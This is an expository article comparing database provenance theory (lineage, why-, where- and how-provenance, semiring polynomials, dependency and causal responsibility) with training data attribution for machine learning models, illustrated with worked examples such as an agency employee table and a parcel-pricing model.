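# Data provenance theory and the attribution of model behavior to training data

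## What provenance and training data attribution each ask

Data provenance is the study, within database research, of where a piece of data came from and how a computation produced it. In machine learning, researchers use training data attribution to estimate how much each training example, or group of examples, contributed to something a trained model does. Researchers in both fields start from an output and work back to the inputs behind it. But a database query and a training run are very different computations, and an input can be behind an output in more than one sense.

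### Records and queries

A relational database stores data in tables, whose rows are called records or tuples. A query is a precisely stated question that the system answers by selecting, combining and merging records. *Provenance and Probabilities in Relational Databases* (Senellart, 2017) uses a table of seven employees of a fictitious intelligence agency. John and Paul are in New York; Dave, Magdalen and Nancy are in Paris; and Ellen and Susan are in Berlin. One query finds the cities with at least two employees and returns all three.

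Users often want to know more than a query's answer, such as why a city is on the list, where a value came from, how the query arrived at it, what would change if some records were missing, or what security clearance a reader needs to see the result. Senellart defines provenance as extra bookkeeping that the system maintains while it evaluates the query, so that it can answer such questions afterwards. In the agency table, for example, deleting John's record would remove New York from the list, but deleting Dave's would not remove Paris, because two people, Magdalen and Nancy, would still be there.

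### Training runs and the retraining function

A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training uses examples to set them. A loss measures how badly the model does on an example, and gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly changing the parameters a little in the direction that reduces it fastest.

Suppose a model prices a parcel by multiplying its weight by a slope, which is the model's only parameter. It has three training examples: A, a 1 kg parcel that cost €2; B, a 2 kg parcel that cost €4; and C, a 1 kg parcel that cost €5. The loss is the sum of the squared errors, and the step size is 0.05. Gradient descent starts at a slope of 0, moves to 1.5, then 2.1, then 2.34, and settles at 2.5, where the loss is lowest. The trained model prices a 2 kg parcel at €5.

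Language models are trained the same way, with billions of parameters. Their training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the loss is high wherever the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Pretraining runs this procedure over a huge general collection of text. Fine-tuning continues it on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

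Chance also affects the trained model. The parameters of a neural network usually start at random values, and the examples arrive in small batches in shuffled order. A random seed is the number that fixes these choices. The seed hardly matters for the parcel model, since there is a single best slope and every run ends up there. It does matter for deep networks, and *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that training twice on the same dataset can yield different models.

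Attribution requires defining both the behavior to be explained and the units of training data that can get credit for it. A behavior is any measurable function of a trained model, such as its loss on one question or how often it gives a certain kind of answer. A training unit is whatever a method credits or removes as one piece. Most work uses single examples, but *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also lists methods that use tokens, groups of examples or whole domains. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Riedl, 2026) measures behavior as performance on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. It found scores for single documents too noisy to show which parts of a pretraining corpus support which abilities, so it added them up over 576 combinations of format and topic.

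The choice of behavior can change which training examples rank as most influential. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed influence for a simple image classifier. When they replaced the loss on a test image with another reasonable measure of the model's answer, the ranking of training examples often changed, even though both calculations were exact.

With both fixed, one can define the retraining function. Choose a subset S of the training units, train a model on S alone, and measure the behavior. The number that comes out is F(S). For the parcel model, with the price of a 2 kg parcel as the behavior, the best slope is the sum of weight times price divided by the sum of squared weights, so F takes a moment to compute:

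| Training examples S | Slope | F(S), price of a 2 kg parcel |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2.5 | €5.00 |
| A, B | 2.0 | €4.00 |
| B, C | 2.6 | €5.20 |
| A, C | 3.5 | €7.00 |

Dropping C, the expensive parcel, lowers the predicted price by €1, and dropping B raises it by €2. Where the seed matters, F(S) can be defined as either an average over many seeds, which describes the training procedure, or the value for one fixed seed, which describes one particular model. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) distinguish the two and argue that people who ask about a deployed model usually want the second. They also use a slightly more general function that gives every example a weight, where zero means removal.

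For most models no formula gives F, so finding each value requires a training run. This is affordable for small models. According to figures that Willison (2026) posted, a model at the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, now takes about three hours and $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000 originally. A thousand retrainings would cost $73,000. Frontier models are far more expensive. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts the most expensive single runs at hundreds of millions of dollars each.

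A developer on that scale might be able to compute a handful of values of F, but attribution needs far more. Learning what each of a million documents does when removed alone takes a million retrainings, and even twenty examples have more than a million subsets. *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) estimates that merely testing an attribution method takes hundreds of retrainings. Nautival could run that test on a small transformer (the network design behind current language models) but not on models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Researchers are therefore interested in estimators, which predict F(S) without the retraining.

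### Three questions under one word

Writers on language models use "provenance" loosely. In the survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), it means tracking the origins of data sources. Riedl uses it to mean which regions of the corpus support an ability. The database sense is broader than both. The word covers at least three questions: where an item came from (origin), how the computation produced the output (derivation), and what the output would have been without some input (removal).

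The questions of provenance and attribution can easily have different answers. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a bridge opened in 1932, when it actually opened in 1923. An old guidebook transposed the digits, forty websites copied the guidebook, and the model's pretraining data included the websites but not the book.

The false date originated in the guidebook, which was not in the model's training data. The model's answer derives from the gradient steps on the forty pages and on a great deal of unrelated text, from which the model learned what a bridge is and that a question beginning with "when" calls for a year. Removing any one of the forty pages would probably not change the answer, because the other thirty-nine repeat the mistake. Removing all forty probably would, perhaps to 1923, perhaps to some other wrong year.

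Forty copies is a plausible number. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that pretraining data may state a fact such as Marie Curie's birthplace in dozens of differently worded articles. Alternatively, the training data might contain no date for this bridge, and the model might have produced a believable one. Then nobody can name an origin for "1932", although removing some page about a neighboring bridge might still change the answer.

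In the agency table example, as with the forty pages, no single deletion removes Paris from the result. But a record of the derivation would list the three pairs of employees that each put Paris there, so a reader could tell without rerunning the query that two of the three people must be deleted before Paris disappears.

Experiments with real models also show some of the split between origin and removal. In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for tabular data on 5,000 artificial tasks, each with a record of the recipe that generated it. They scored the tasks with several attribution methods, removed some, and retrained. Removing the 5% that scored highest under influence functions, a family of first-order estimates, lowered accuracy on real datasets by 0.013 on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1. Removing the same number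 at random lowered it by 0.002 on average, so the scores did identify tasks that affected accuracy. Another method, TracIn, was better at finding tasks whose recorded recipe matched the behavior under study, a reliance on misleading shortcuts. Yet among those tasks, removing TracIn's picks did less damage than removing the picks of influence functions. The margins are small and the random controls few, so the ranking of the two methods may not hold elsewhere. Whichever method ranks higher, a record of how a task was generated is separate information from a measurement of what the model does without that task.

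People with practical problems want answers to these questions. In April 2024 the privacy organization noyb filed a complaint with the Austrian regulator on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. European data protection law gives people the right to have false data about them corrected or erased and to learn its source. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything about the man. Fortune (2024) reported that the complaint covered OpenAI's failure to disclose either what data led ChatGPT to the false date or where that data came from. A company could answer one of these questions without answering the other. About nineteen months after the filing, noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed the case as pending.

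Developers also need to trace unwanted behavior to its cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, from GPT-5.1 on, began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The signal had favored outputs with creatures in them, the habit spread to answers outside that personality, and the fine-tuning data for a later model contained many of the same words. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company had to suppress the habit with a written instruction. The delay caused little more than embarrassment, but *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) lists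 more serious behaviors that researchers have traced to training data, including reciting private records and carrying vulnerabilities planted by a few poisoned examples.

*Attribution in the Age of AI* (2026), published by the licensing organization Creative Commons, is optimistic that AI systems can credit their sources. Researchers at MIT are less optimistic about image generators. Their August 2026 press release, *When AI art has no author* (WebWire), reports that removing any single image, or every image by a given artist, from a large training set often leaves the generated picture unchanged. If payment depended on removal effects, many artists would earn nothing, which seems odd given that the developer used their work.

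A wrong answer has different consequences in each case. If a company deletes the wrong pages, its model will still give the false birthday, and the company may not find out until it has paid for another training run. A licensing scheme that traces pictures incorrectly pays the wrong people.

### Carrying the definitions over

Database provenance looks more solid than training data attribution because it has definitions and theorems. One theorem concerns semiring provenance, which records derivations algebraically. It guarantees that a system can record a derivation once in a general form and later compute from it the number of ways to derive a result, or the clearance a reader needs, with the same answers as if it had tracked each from the start.

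Attribution has estimators and test scores instead. The usual test removes random subsets of the training data, retrains the model, and correlates a method's predicted changes with the actual changes. A score of 1 means a perfect ordering, and 0 is no better than guessing. Ilyas and Engstrom reached 0.96 on an image classifier with a random 1% of its data removed, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. That score is impressive, but it applies to particular models and removals and doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on others. On a language model with 160 million parameters, Nautival could not distinguish the competing methods from the noise.

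Several authors would like to bring provenance and training data attribution together. Pal, Bau and Miller (2025) state this aim most clearly in *Model Lakes*, a paper about managing large collections of models such as those on Hugging Face. They propose extending three database notions, why-, where- and how-provenance, to models under the name of model attribution. Whether that can be done, and how much of the rigor would survive, is an open question, and there are reasons for doubt on both sides. Nautival notes that existing database provenance systems follow rows through relational operations and do not extend to the arithmetic on large arrays of numbers that makes up a training run. According to *DebugLM* (2026), training also compresses the data into the model's parameters, leaving no explicit link back to it.

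Pal and colleagues acknowledge much of this. Every aspect of training can affect every decision of a model, so they rule out tracking all the inputs and hope to find meaningful sets of concepts that can be tracked efficiently. Their formal training data attribution question is which training items would change the model's decision most if they were absent. That is the removal question, whereas the notions they want to extend were developed to describe origin and derivation. A good record of the derivation also settles the removal question for a query like the one about cities, but it isn't clear what such a record would contain for a trained model.

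## How a query result was derived: lineage, why-, where- and how-provenance

Database researchers have four standard ways to record how a query result was derived: lineage, why-provenance, where-provenance and how-provenance. How-provenance records the most detail, and the theorems that make database provenance look so solid are about it.

### Four records of one result

The table of intelligence-agency employees is enough to illustrate all four kinds of provenance. The query finds cities with at least two employees. It compares pairs of employees, keeps the pairs whose cities match, and from each matching pair returns the city of the employee who appears first in the table. The Paris employees appear in the order Dave, Magdalen, Nancy.

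Lineage is the set of all input records that took part in deriving the result. For Paris it is {Dave, Magdalen, Nancy}. Its main weakness, as Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan point out in *Provenance in Databases* (2009), is that it does not separate records that must occur together from records that can stand in for each other. Someone who sees only the three names cannot tell that any two would have been enough.

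Why-provenance, introduced in *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001), records which combinations of input records produce a result. It is defined using witnesses, which are sets of input records that suffice to produce the result. Any group of employees that includes at least two of Dave, Magdalen and Nancy is a witness for Paris, and so are all seven employees together. Because the number of witnesses can grow exponentially with the size of the database, why-provenance keeps only those that the query itself assembles. For Paris, these are {Dave, Magdalen}, {Dave, Nancy} and {Magdalen, Nancy}.

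The where-provenance of a value is the set of cells from which the query copied it. For "Paris", these are Dave's city and Magdalen's city. Nancy is in two of the three pairs, but she comes second in both, so the query copies nothing from her row. If the query returned the second person's city instead, the output would be identical, but its where-provenance would be Magdalen's city and Nancy's city.

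How-provenance describes how a result was derived as a polynomial. If d, m and n stand for the three records, the polynomial for Paris is dm + dn + mn. Each term is one way to obtain the result, using all the records in that term. In this example, the polynomial contains the same information as why-provenance. It contains more when a query uses one record twice, which adds an exponent, or obtains a result twice from the same records, which adds a coefficient.

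Lineage, why-provenance and how-provenance are therefore increasingly detailed, and each can always be computed from a more detailed one. Where-provenance does not fit into this order. Cheney and colleagues prove that if a query copied a value rather than creating it, the source cells always lie in records that appear in the why-provenance. But Senellart notes that no how-provenance-style annotation of whole records is enough to reconstruct those cells, partly because a record's annotation cannot show where each of its values came from.

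Papers use the terms "why-provenance" and "lineage" inconsistently. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007), which introduced how-provenance, uses "why-provenance" for what later authors call lineage. *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance* (Tannen, 2017) lists three incompatible uses of "lineage", one of which means the smallest witnesses.

### Tokens, sums and products

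Researchers had separately worked out how to query tables with optional records, uncertain records or duplicates, and how to compute lineage. Green and colleagues started from the observation that all of these methods carried an annotation along with each record, and that their calculations on the annotations had the same structure. With duplicates, for example, the annotation is the number of copies. Joining two records multiplies their counts, and merging identical rows adds them.

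The general method begins by giving each input record its own provenance token, which is just a symbol. Each step of the query then computes annotations as well as records:

- A join, which combines matching records from two tables, multiplies their annotations.
- A union, which pools two tables, adds the annotations of any record found in both.
- A projection, which drops columns, adds the annotations of rows that have become identical.
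- A selection multiplies the annotation by 1 if the record meets the condition and by 0 if it does not.

"·" stands for joint use and "+" for alternative use. An annotation of 0 means the record is absent, and 1 marks data that nobody needs to track. Tannen remarks that recording joint use alone would be little more than keeping a log. Assessing trust, for example, requires both operations, because a result that needs both a reliable record and an unreliable one is unreliable, whereas a result that follows from either one alone is reliable.

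"+" and "·" should obey the rules of ordinary algebra because database systems constantly rewrite queries into equivalent ones that run faster, and the annotations should not change when they do. Suppose three tables each hold the same single record, with annotations a, b and c. The order of a union should not matter, so a + b must equal b + a. Joining the first table to the union of the other two gives a·(b + c), while joining it to each of them and then taking the union gives a·b + a·c, so these must be equal too. A selection that no record satisfies should leave an empty table, which requires a·0 = 0.

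Green and colleagues prove that the usual identities for union, join, projection and selection hold for annotated tables if and only if the annotations form a commutative semiring. This is a set with an addition and a multiplication, both associative and commutative, in which multiplication distributes over addition and 0 and 1 behave as they do in ordinary arithmetic. It need not have subtraction or division.

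The framework omits two identities that hold for sets: pooling a set with itself changes nothing, and neither does joining it with itself. They are left out because practical databases allow duplicates, and in a table with duplicates either operation can change the number of copies.

### The example of p, r and s

Green and colleagues' own example has three records:

| A | B | C | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
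| a | b | c | p |
| d | b | e | r |
| f | g | e | s |

The query is π_AC((π_AB R ⋈ π_BC R) ∪ (π_AC R ⋈ π_BC R)), where R is the table, π keeps the named columns and ⋈ is a join. It takes every ordered pair of records, including each record paired with itself, and compares their B values and their C values. For each match, it outputs the first record's A value with the second record's C value.

Take r with itself. It agrees with itself on B and on C, so it yields (d, e) twice, each time with annotation r·r. Next take r followed by s. They agree on C only, so they yield (d, e) once more, with annotation r·s. No other pair gives d and e together, and the sum is r² + r² + rs, or 2r² + rs. The same steps starting from s give (f, e) the polynomial 2s² + rs. The full output is:

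| Result | Lineage | Why-provenance | How-provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, c) | {p} | {p} | 2p² |
| (a, e) | {p, r} | {p, r} | pr |
| (d, c) | {p, r} | {p, r} | pr |
| (d, e) | {r, s} | {r} or {r, s} | 2r² + rs |
| (f, e) | {r, s} | {s} or {r, s} | 2s² + rs |

The results (d, e) and (f, e) have the same lineage, so lineage can't show that they would be affected differently if r turned out to be wrong and someone deleted it. We can find the effect by setting r to 0 in each result's polynomial. For (d, e), 2r² + rs becomes 0, so the result disappears. For (f, e), 2s² + rs becomes 2s², so the result survives with two derivations.

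Green and colleagues use the example to argue that "why-provenance", by which they mean lineage, records too little. Why-provenance in the usual sense passes this test, since {r} and {s} appear in different rows of the table, but it fails to count how many times a result occurs. Suppose the table holds two copies of p, five of r and one of s. Running the query on these duplicates produces (d, e) 2·5² + 5·1 = 55 times, whereas adding up the why-provenance as r + rs gives only 10.

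### Computing once and evaluating later

The polynomial can be worked out without knowing how many copies of each input row there are. Substituting those numbers afterwards gives 55. Green and colleagues prove that this method always works, and not only for counts.

The proof depends on semiring homomorphisms, which translate one kind of annotation into another while preserving the arithmetic, so that h(a + b) = h(a) + h(b), h(a·b) = h(a)·h(b), h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. A query is positive if it uses only selection, projection, join, union and the renaming of columns. A translation h satisfies h(q(R)) = q(h(R)) for every positive query q and every annotated table R if and only if h is a homomorphism. The equation means that translating the annotations before running the query gives the same result as translating them afterward.

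The factorization theorem follows. Let R be a table with annotations from any commutative semiring, let R̄ be the same table with a token on each record, and let v assign to each token the annotation that its record has in R. Then

q(R) = Eval_v(q(R̄)),

where Eval_v replaces the tokens in each polynomial by their values and does the arithmetic. The system runs the query once, on tokens. Any later question that has the right algebra needs only substitution.

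Tannen has a small example with five records. Sue's notes list what cats eat: mice (p) and rats (q). Val's notes list colors: gray mice (r), red mice (s) and gray rats (t). A query for the colors of a cat's food returns gray, with polynomial pr + qt, and red, with polynomial ps. Those two polynomials answer four different questions:

| Question | "+" becomes | "·" becomes | p and q | r | s | t | Gray | Red |
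|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it trustworthy? | or | and | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| What clearance does a reader need? | the lower | the higher | public | top secret | top secret | confidential | confidential | top secret |
| How confident can one be? | the larger | product | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| What does it cost to buy? | the smaller | sum | $10 | $6 | $1 | $8 | $16 | $11 |

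Substituting probabilities directly for the tokens can give the wrong answer. In the table with p, r and s, suppose that r is present with probability 0.5 and, independently, s with probability 0.1. Putting these numbers into 2r² + rs gives 0.55. The right answer is 0.5, because (d, e) appears exactly when r is present. The three derivations overlap, and adding their probabilities counts the overlap several times. The tokens should instead stand for events, with "+" as "or" and "·" as "and", and one then computes the probability of the combined event. The theorem covers everything except that final step, which can be very slow. Sen, Maniu and Senellart (2025) note in *ProvSQL* that computing such probabilities is #P-hard, so an efficient method for all queries is very unlikely to exist.

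Homomorphisms also explain how some notions of provenance can be derived from others. Dropping the coefficients from 2r² + rs leaves r² + rs, and dropping the exponents as well leaves r + rs, which is the why-provenance. Discarding any witness that contains a smaller one then leaves only r. Collecting every symbol from r + rs instead gives the lineage {r, s}. Each step loses information that cannot be recovered. Lineage can also include a record that makes no difference to whether the result survives, whichever other records are deleted. Here that record is s, which affects only the number of copies of the result.

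If the tokens take the values true and false, the polynomial becomes what Senellart calls Boolean provenance. For every subset of the input records, it gives whether the result would appear if the database held only that subset. This is the query's counterpart of the retraining function F(S). Boolean provenance exists for any query in any language, since its definition only requires running the query. Computing it directly from the definition takes 2ⁿ runs for n records, but for a positive query, a single run on tokens yields a polynomial that gives the answer for every subset. A comparable method for neural networks would leave little need for attribution estimators.

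### Equivalent queries with different provenance

Rewriting a query can change the provenance of its output even if the output never changes. Cheney and colleagues give an example with a table containing the rows (1, 2), (1, 3) and (4, 2), labeled t, u and w here. One query copies the table. Another copies each row if some row in the table has the same first value. Every row matches itself, so the two queries return the same rows on every possible table. For the row (1, 2), however, the plain copy gives the polynomial t, and the copy with the condition gives t² + tu. The why-provenance changes from {t} alone to {t} or {t, u}.

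The semiring laws do not prevent this, because the two queries are equivalent only when duplicates don't matter, and the framework leaves out identities that hold only under that condition. In *Provenance Analysis and Semiring Semantics for First-Order Logic*, Grädel and Tannen (2024) observe the same thing in logic, where "φ or φ" means the same as φ but generally has more proofs.

Provenance can be defined so that it doesn't depend on how the query is written. Buneman and colleagues showed that the smallest witnesses are the same for all equivalent queries, and in this example {t} is the only one. For where-provenance, Cheney and colleagues describe a system, DBNotes, that can collect the source cells from every equivalent version of the query.

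Whether stability is desirable depends on the question. The query with the condition did match (1, 2) against (1, 3), so a faithful history of the computation should mention u. Someone asking what the result depends on would consider u irrelevant. The same choice would arise in machine learning, where two training procedures could produce the same model from every dataset, and so have the same F, but through quite different steps.

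### Negation

Senellart's other query on the agency table selects cities with exactly one employee. It returns nothing, since every city has at least two. Removing John from the table adds New York to the output, because Paul is then the only employee there. No polynomial in "+" and "·" can represent this, because setting tokens to 0 can remove results but never create them.

Cui, Widom and Wiener, who defined lineage, extended it to differences between tables, but only coarsely. If a record is in one table and not in another, its lineage includes the whole of the other table. A more refined approach adds a form of subtraction called monus, written ⊖. For counts, a ⊖ b is a − b or 0, whichever is larger, and for truth values it is "a and not b". With t₁ for John and t₂ for Paul, New York gets the expression (t₁ + t₂) ⊖ t₁t₂, which is true when exactly one of them is present.

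Senellart notes that "·" need not distribute over ⊖, so two very similar queries may get different provenance. With ⊖, polynomials are also no longer the most general structure. One still exists, but it consists of little more than unsimplified expressions.

Monus also doesn't represent absent facts, and in 2017 Tannen still considered it unclear how to track them. Grädel and Tannen rewrite a logical statement until "not" applies only to single facts, then give the absence of each fact its own token. If x stands for the presence of a fact, x̄ stands for its absence, and x·x̄ = 0 because the two never hold together. With these tokens, "+" and "·" are enough again. A user can ask why an expected answer is missing, or which changes to the data would repair a violated rule. But one has to fix a finite list of possible facts in advance, including all the false ones.

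### Totals

Many queries compute a sum, a maximum or an average, and tokens on records cannot handle these either. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, prove this with a table of two values, 10 with token x and 20 with token y. The maximum is 10 if only the first record is present and 20 if both are. The annotation on the answer "10" would therefore have to be true when only x is present and false when both x and y are. But a polynomial with "+" and "·" never goes from true to false when a record is added.

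One could add some form of negation and list every possible answer with its own condition. For sums this quickly becomes hopeless, since n salaries can have as many as 2ⁿ different totals. Amsterdamer and colleagues annotate the values instead. If three employees earn 20, 10 and 15 and have tokens p₁, p₂ and p₃, their total salary is the formal expression

p₁⊗20 + p₂⊗10 + p₃⊗15.

The symbol ⊗ attaches a token to a number without calculating anything. With one copy of each record, the total is 45. Setting p₃ to 0 deletes the third employee's record and gives 30. With 2, 3 and 1 copies, the total is 85. Replacing the outer "+" with a minimum gives the lowest salary. The expression grows only in proportion to the number of records, and substituting values for the tokens still gives the same result before or after the query.

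The same device works on the model that prices parcels, whose best slope is one sum divided by another. With tokens a, b and c for the three examples, the sum of weight times price is a⊗2 + b⊗8 + c⊗5, and the sum of squared weights is a⊗1 + b⊗4 + c⊗1. Setting c to 0 gives 10/5, a slope of 2, and a price of €4 for a 2 kg parcel, just as retraining on A and B did. The framework doesn't cover division, but one can divide after replacing the tokens with numbers. For this model, provenance yields the entire retraining function with very little computation because the trained slope is a simple formula in two sums, which deep networks don't have.

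Difficulties return when a query uses a total in a further step, such as keeping only the departments whose salaries add up to a certain amount. Whether the condition holds depends on tokens that have no values yet. Amsterdamer and colleagues therefore treat the whole comparison as a new token and evaluate it once the original tokens have values.

### Loops

A recursive query feeds its own results back in. The usual example is a road map: one place leads to another if there is a road between them, or if the first leads to some place that leads to the second. Suppose there is a road from d that loops back to d, with token s. If v is the annotation of "d leads to d", the rule gives v = s + v². Substituting this equation into itself over and over produces

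v = s + s² + 2s³ + 5s⁴ + 14s⁵ + …

The term 5s⁴ means that there are five ways to build a trip of four laps from shorter trips. The series has infinitely many terms, so a polynomial can't represent it. Green and colleagues therefore use infinite series and prove a version of the factorization theorem for semirings in which infinite sums are defined. They also give an algorithm that decides which results have finite provenance.

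For many purposes the infinitely many terms don't matter. Finding the lowest-cost route, for example, doesn't require considering routes with extra loops. Tannen describes a kind of polynomial with the additional law a + ab = a, which lets a simpler derivation absorb any that uses the same inputs and more. The series for v then reduces to s, and the provenance of every recursive query becomes finite. This provenance still gives correct costs and confidence scores, but it can no longer be used to count derivations.

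### What current systems cover

Cheney and colleagues divide provenance systems into eager and lazy ones. Eager systems carry annotations through the query, which slows it down and takes up storage. Lazy systems reconstruct the provenance on request from the source data, the query and the output. They add no overhead to the original query, but they cannot work once the source data is gone.

ProvSQL, an extension to the PostgreSQL database, is a recent eager system. Sen and colleagues report that it handles tables with duplicates, differences (through monus) and totals in the last step of a query. It can also compute probabilities and where-provenance. It stores provenance as a circuit, a network in which each repeated expression is saved only once. On databases of several gigabytes, tracking made queries take about two to three times as long overall.

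For differences between tables with duplicates, Sen and colleagues chose a variant of the usual definition in ProvSQL, because tracking provenance under the usual one is intractable. ProvSQL accepts queries that use a total in a later step, but they say that such queries still have no clear meaning for arbitrary semirings. For unsupported queries, the system displays an error message rather than attempting a doubtful answer.

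Most earlier systems are now hard or impossible to run. Sen and colleagues report that several work only on obsolete versions of PostgreSQL, and that one no longer compiles because parts of it were on servers that have disappeared.

### Why the theory works for queries

ProvSQL can reject a query because it supports a defined set of operations. Positive queries need only about half a dozen operators, each with a fixed rule for its annotations. This restriction alone might not exclude machine learning. *Provenance, Semirings, and K-Relations*, a university lecture by Suciu (2026), shows that a table annotated with real numbers is a matrix with its zeros left out, and that multiplying two matrices is a join followed by a sum. Much of a training run consists of such multiplications. But in Suciu's tables the annotations are the numbers themselves, and attaching tokens to those numbers is a further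 problem.

Database researchers had also long agreed on which queries built from these operators should count as equivalent, and the semiring laws follow from that agreement. The guarantees can weaken for other operations. *Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics* (Bourgaux, Ozaki and Peñaloza, 2023) extends the framework to collections of general rules, such as "every professor is an employee", where both rules and facts carry tokens. It shows that translating annotations afterwards gives the right answer for semirings in which a + a = a, a condition that excludes counting because 1 + 1 is not 1. Nobody has a comparable list of identities that training runs should satisfy.

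It also helps that most query results depend on few records. The polynomial for Paris includes three of the seven employees, and it would still include only three if the agency hired a million people in other cities. One exception is a grand total over the whole table, whose expression is as long as the table. Nearly every output of a neural network is like that total, because each training example can shift parameters that all later outputs use.

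Finally, the core of the theory covers monotone queries, for which adding records never removes a result. This is why two operations suffice and why setting a token to 0 has a clear meaning. Training is not monotone even in the parcel model, where removing C lowers the predicted price and removing B raises it.

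## Provenance as dependence and as cause

How-provenance needs a rule for every operator in a query, and nobody has such rules for training. Other definitions of provenance refer only to how an output changes when an input changes. They treat the computation as a function from inputs to outputs, so they apply to any program, including a training run with a fixed seed.

### Which inputs can change the output

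Programmers have long worked with dependence in this sense. Program slicing, a debugging method, identifies the parts of a program that could have affected a wrong value, and security researchers use similar methods to check that secret inputs cannot influence public outputs. *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (Cheney, Ahmed and Acar, 2007) applied the idea to databases. In the paper's example, a query averages the weights of the proteins involved in each chemical reaction, and one average comes out negative. That average depends on the weights used to compute it, one of which is −700, and on the identifiers that match proteins to reactions, since a different identifier would bring in a different protein. It does not depend on any protein's name, so someone looking for the mistake can ignore the names.

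To make this precise, they put a label on each part of the input and let each part of the output carry a set of labels. Write v ≡_c v′ if two labeled values are identical, labels included, except possibly in parts that carry the label c. A function F on labeled values is dependency-correct if, for every label c and all inputs v and v′,

v ≡_c v′ implies F(v) ≡_c F(v′).

Changing the part of the input labeled c to any other value, while leaving the rest alone, can change only the parts of the output labeled c. Those parts might change but need not.

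Their smallest example is the function

f(x, y) = y if x = 0, and x + 1 otherwise.

The input x has the label a, and y has the label b. When x is 0 and y is 7, the output is 7. Changing y to 8 gives 8, and changing x to 3 instead gives 4, so the output needs both labels. When x is 3 and y is 7, the output is 4. Changing x can alter it, but changing y alone cannot, so the label a is enough.

Dependence differs from where-provenance. When x is 0, the function copies its output from y, so the output's where-provenance includes only y. But the output also depends on x, because x determines whether the function copies y.

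Labeling every output of f with both a and b is also correct, because only a missing label can violate the definition. For the same reason, labeling every part of the output with every input is correct for any program, but it gives no information about the program.

A useful labeling is minimal, meaning that dropping any label would make it incorrect. Cheney and colleagues prove that no algorithm can find minimal labels for all queries. If one could, we could use it to decide whether a yes-or-no query is constant, meaning that its answer is the same on every database. This is because a constant query needs no labels, and any other query needs at least one on some database. We could then decide whether any two queries agree on every database, by adding an unrelated true-or-false input z and checking whether the query "the two queries give the same answer, or z is true" is constant. But it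 is known that no algorithm can decide in general whether two queries agree on every database. Even for formulas built only from "and", "or" and "not", finding minimal labels is as hard as deciding whether a formula is always true, for which no efficient method is known.

Dependence can be tracked approximately by labeling each part of the input and using a separate rule for each operation to pass labels to its result. A sum gets the labels of all the numbers in it. The result of an if-statement gets the labels of the condition and of the branch that ran, but not of the other branch. These rules never omit a necessary label, but they can add unnecessary ones. For example, subtracting a table from itself always leaves an empty table, yet the rules give that result every label in the original.

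Such rules would work badly for training. In the parcel model, the first gradient step adds up the errors on A, B and C, so the slope carries all three labels from then on. This set of labels is minimal, since changing the price of any of the three parcels would change the slope. But the labels don't record the degree of dependence. An example that shifts a prediction by a billionth of a cent gets the same label as one that doubles it, which is a reason to want a version of dependence that tolerates small changes.

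Lineage can fail this test when a query involves negation. Subtracting the table {1, 3} from the table {1, 2} leaves {2}. If the 1 in {1, 2} were a 4, the result would be {4, 2}. But the lineage of the row 2 consists of that row and all of {1, 3}, and omits the 1 in {1, 2}.

Dependency provenance, like where-provenance, falls outside the semiring framework. *Provenance Traces* (Cheney, Acar and Ahmed, 2008) shows that a full trace of the execution is enough to extract both, as well as the polynomials. For f with x at 0, such a trace would record that the test "x = 0" succeeded and that the function then copied y. The paper also proves that a trace is enough to determine how the output would change if the input changed. Cheney, Acar and Ahmed propose traces as a candidate for the most detailed provenance possible, but doubt that a large database system could practically store them.

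### Causes and responsibility

A label marks an input that might matter, but people who trace an error or an odd result usually want to know how much each input matters. Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, adapted definitions of causality by Halpern, Pearl and Chockler to the deletion of database records. For a record t and an answer that the query returns:

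- t is a counterfactual cause if deleting t alone removes the answer.
- A contingency set for t is a set Γ of other records such that the answer survives the deletion of Γ but not the deletion of Γ and t together.
- t is an actual cause if it has a contingency set, which may be empty.
- The responsibility of t is 1/(1 + |Γ|) for its smallest contingency set Γ, or 0 if it has none.

Suppose two duplicate records, x and y, are each enough to produce a result, so its polynomial is x + y. Someone who tested one deletion at a time would see no change and conclude that neither record matters, even though deleting both would remove the result. Record x is an actual cause with contingency set {y}, y is one with contingency set {x}, and each has responsibility 1/2. In the bridge example, if the model gives the wrong date as long as any of the forty pages remains, each page has responsibility 1/40.

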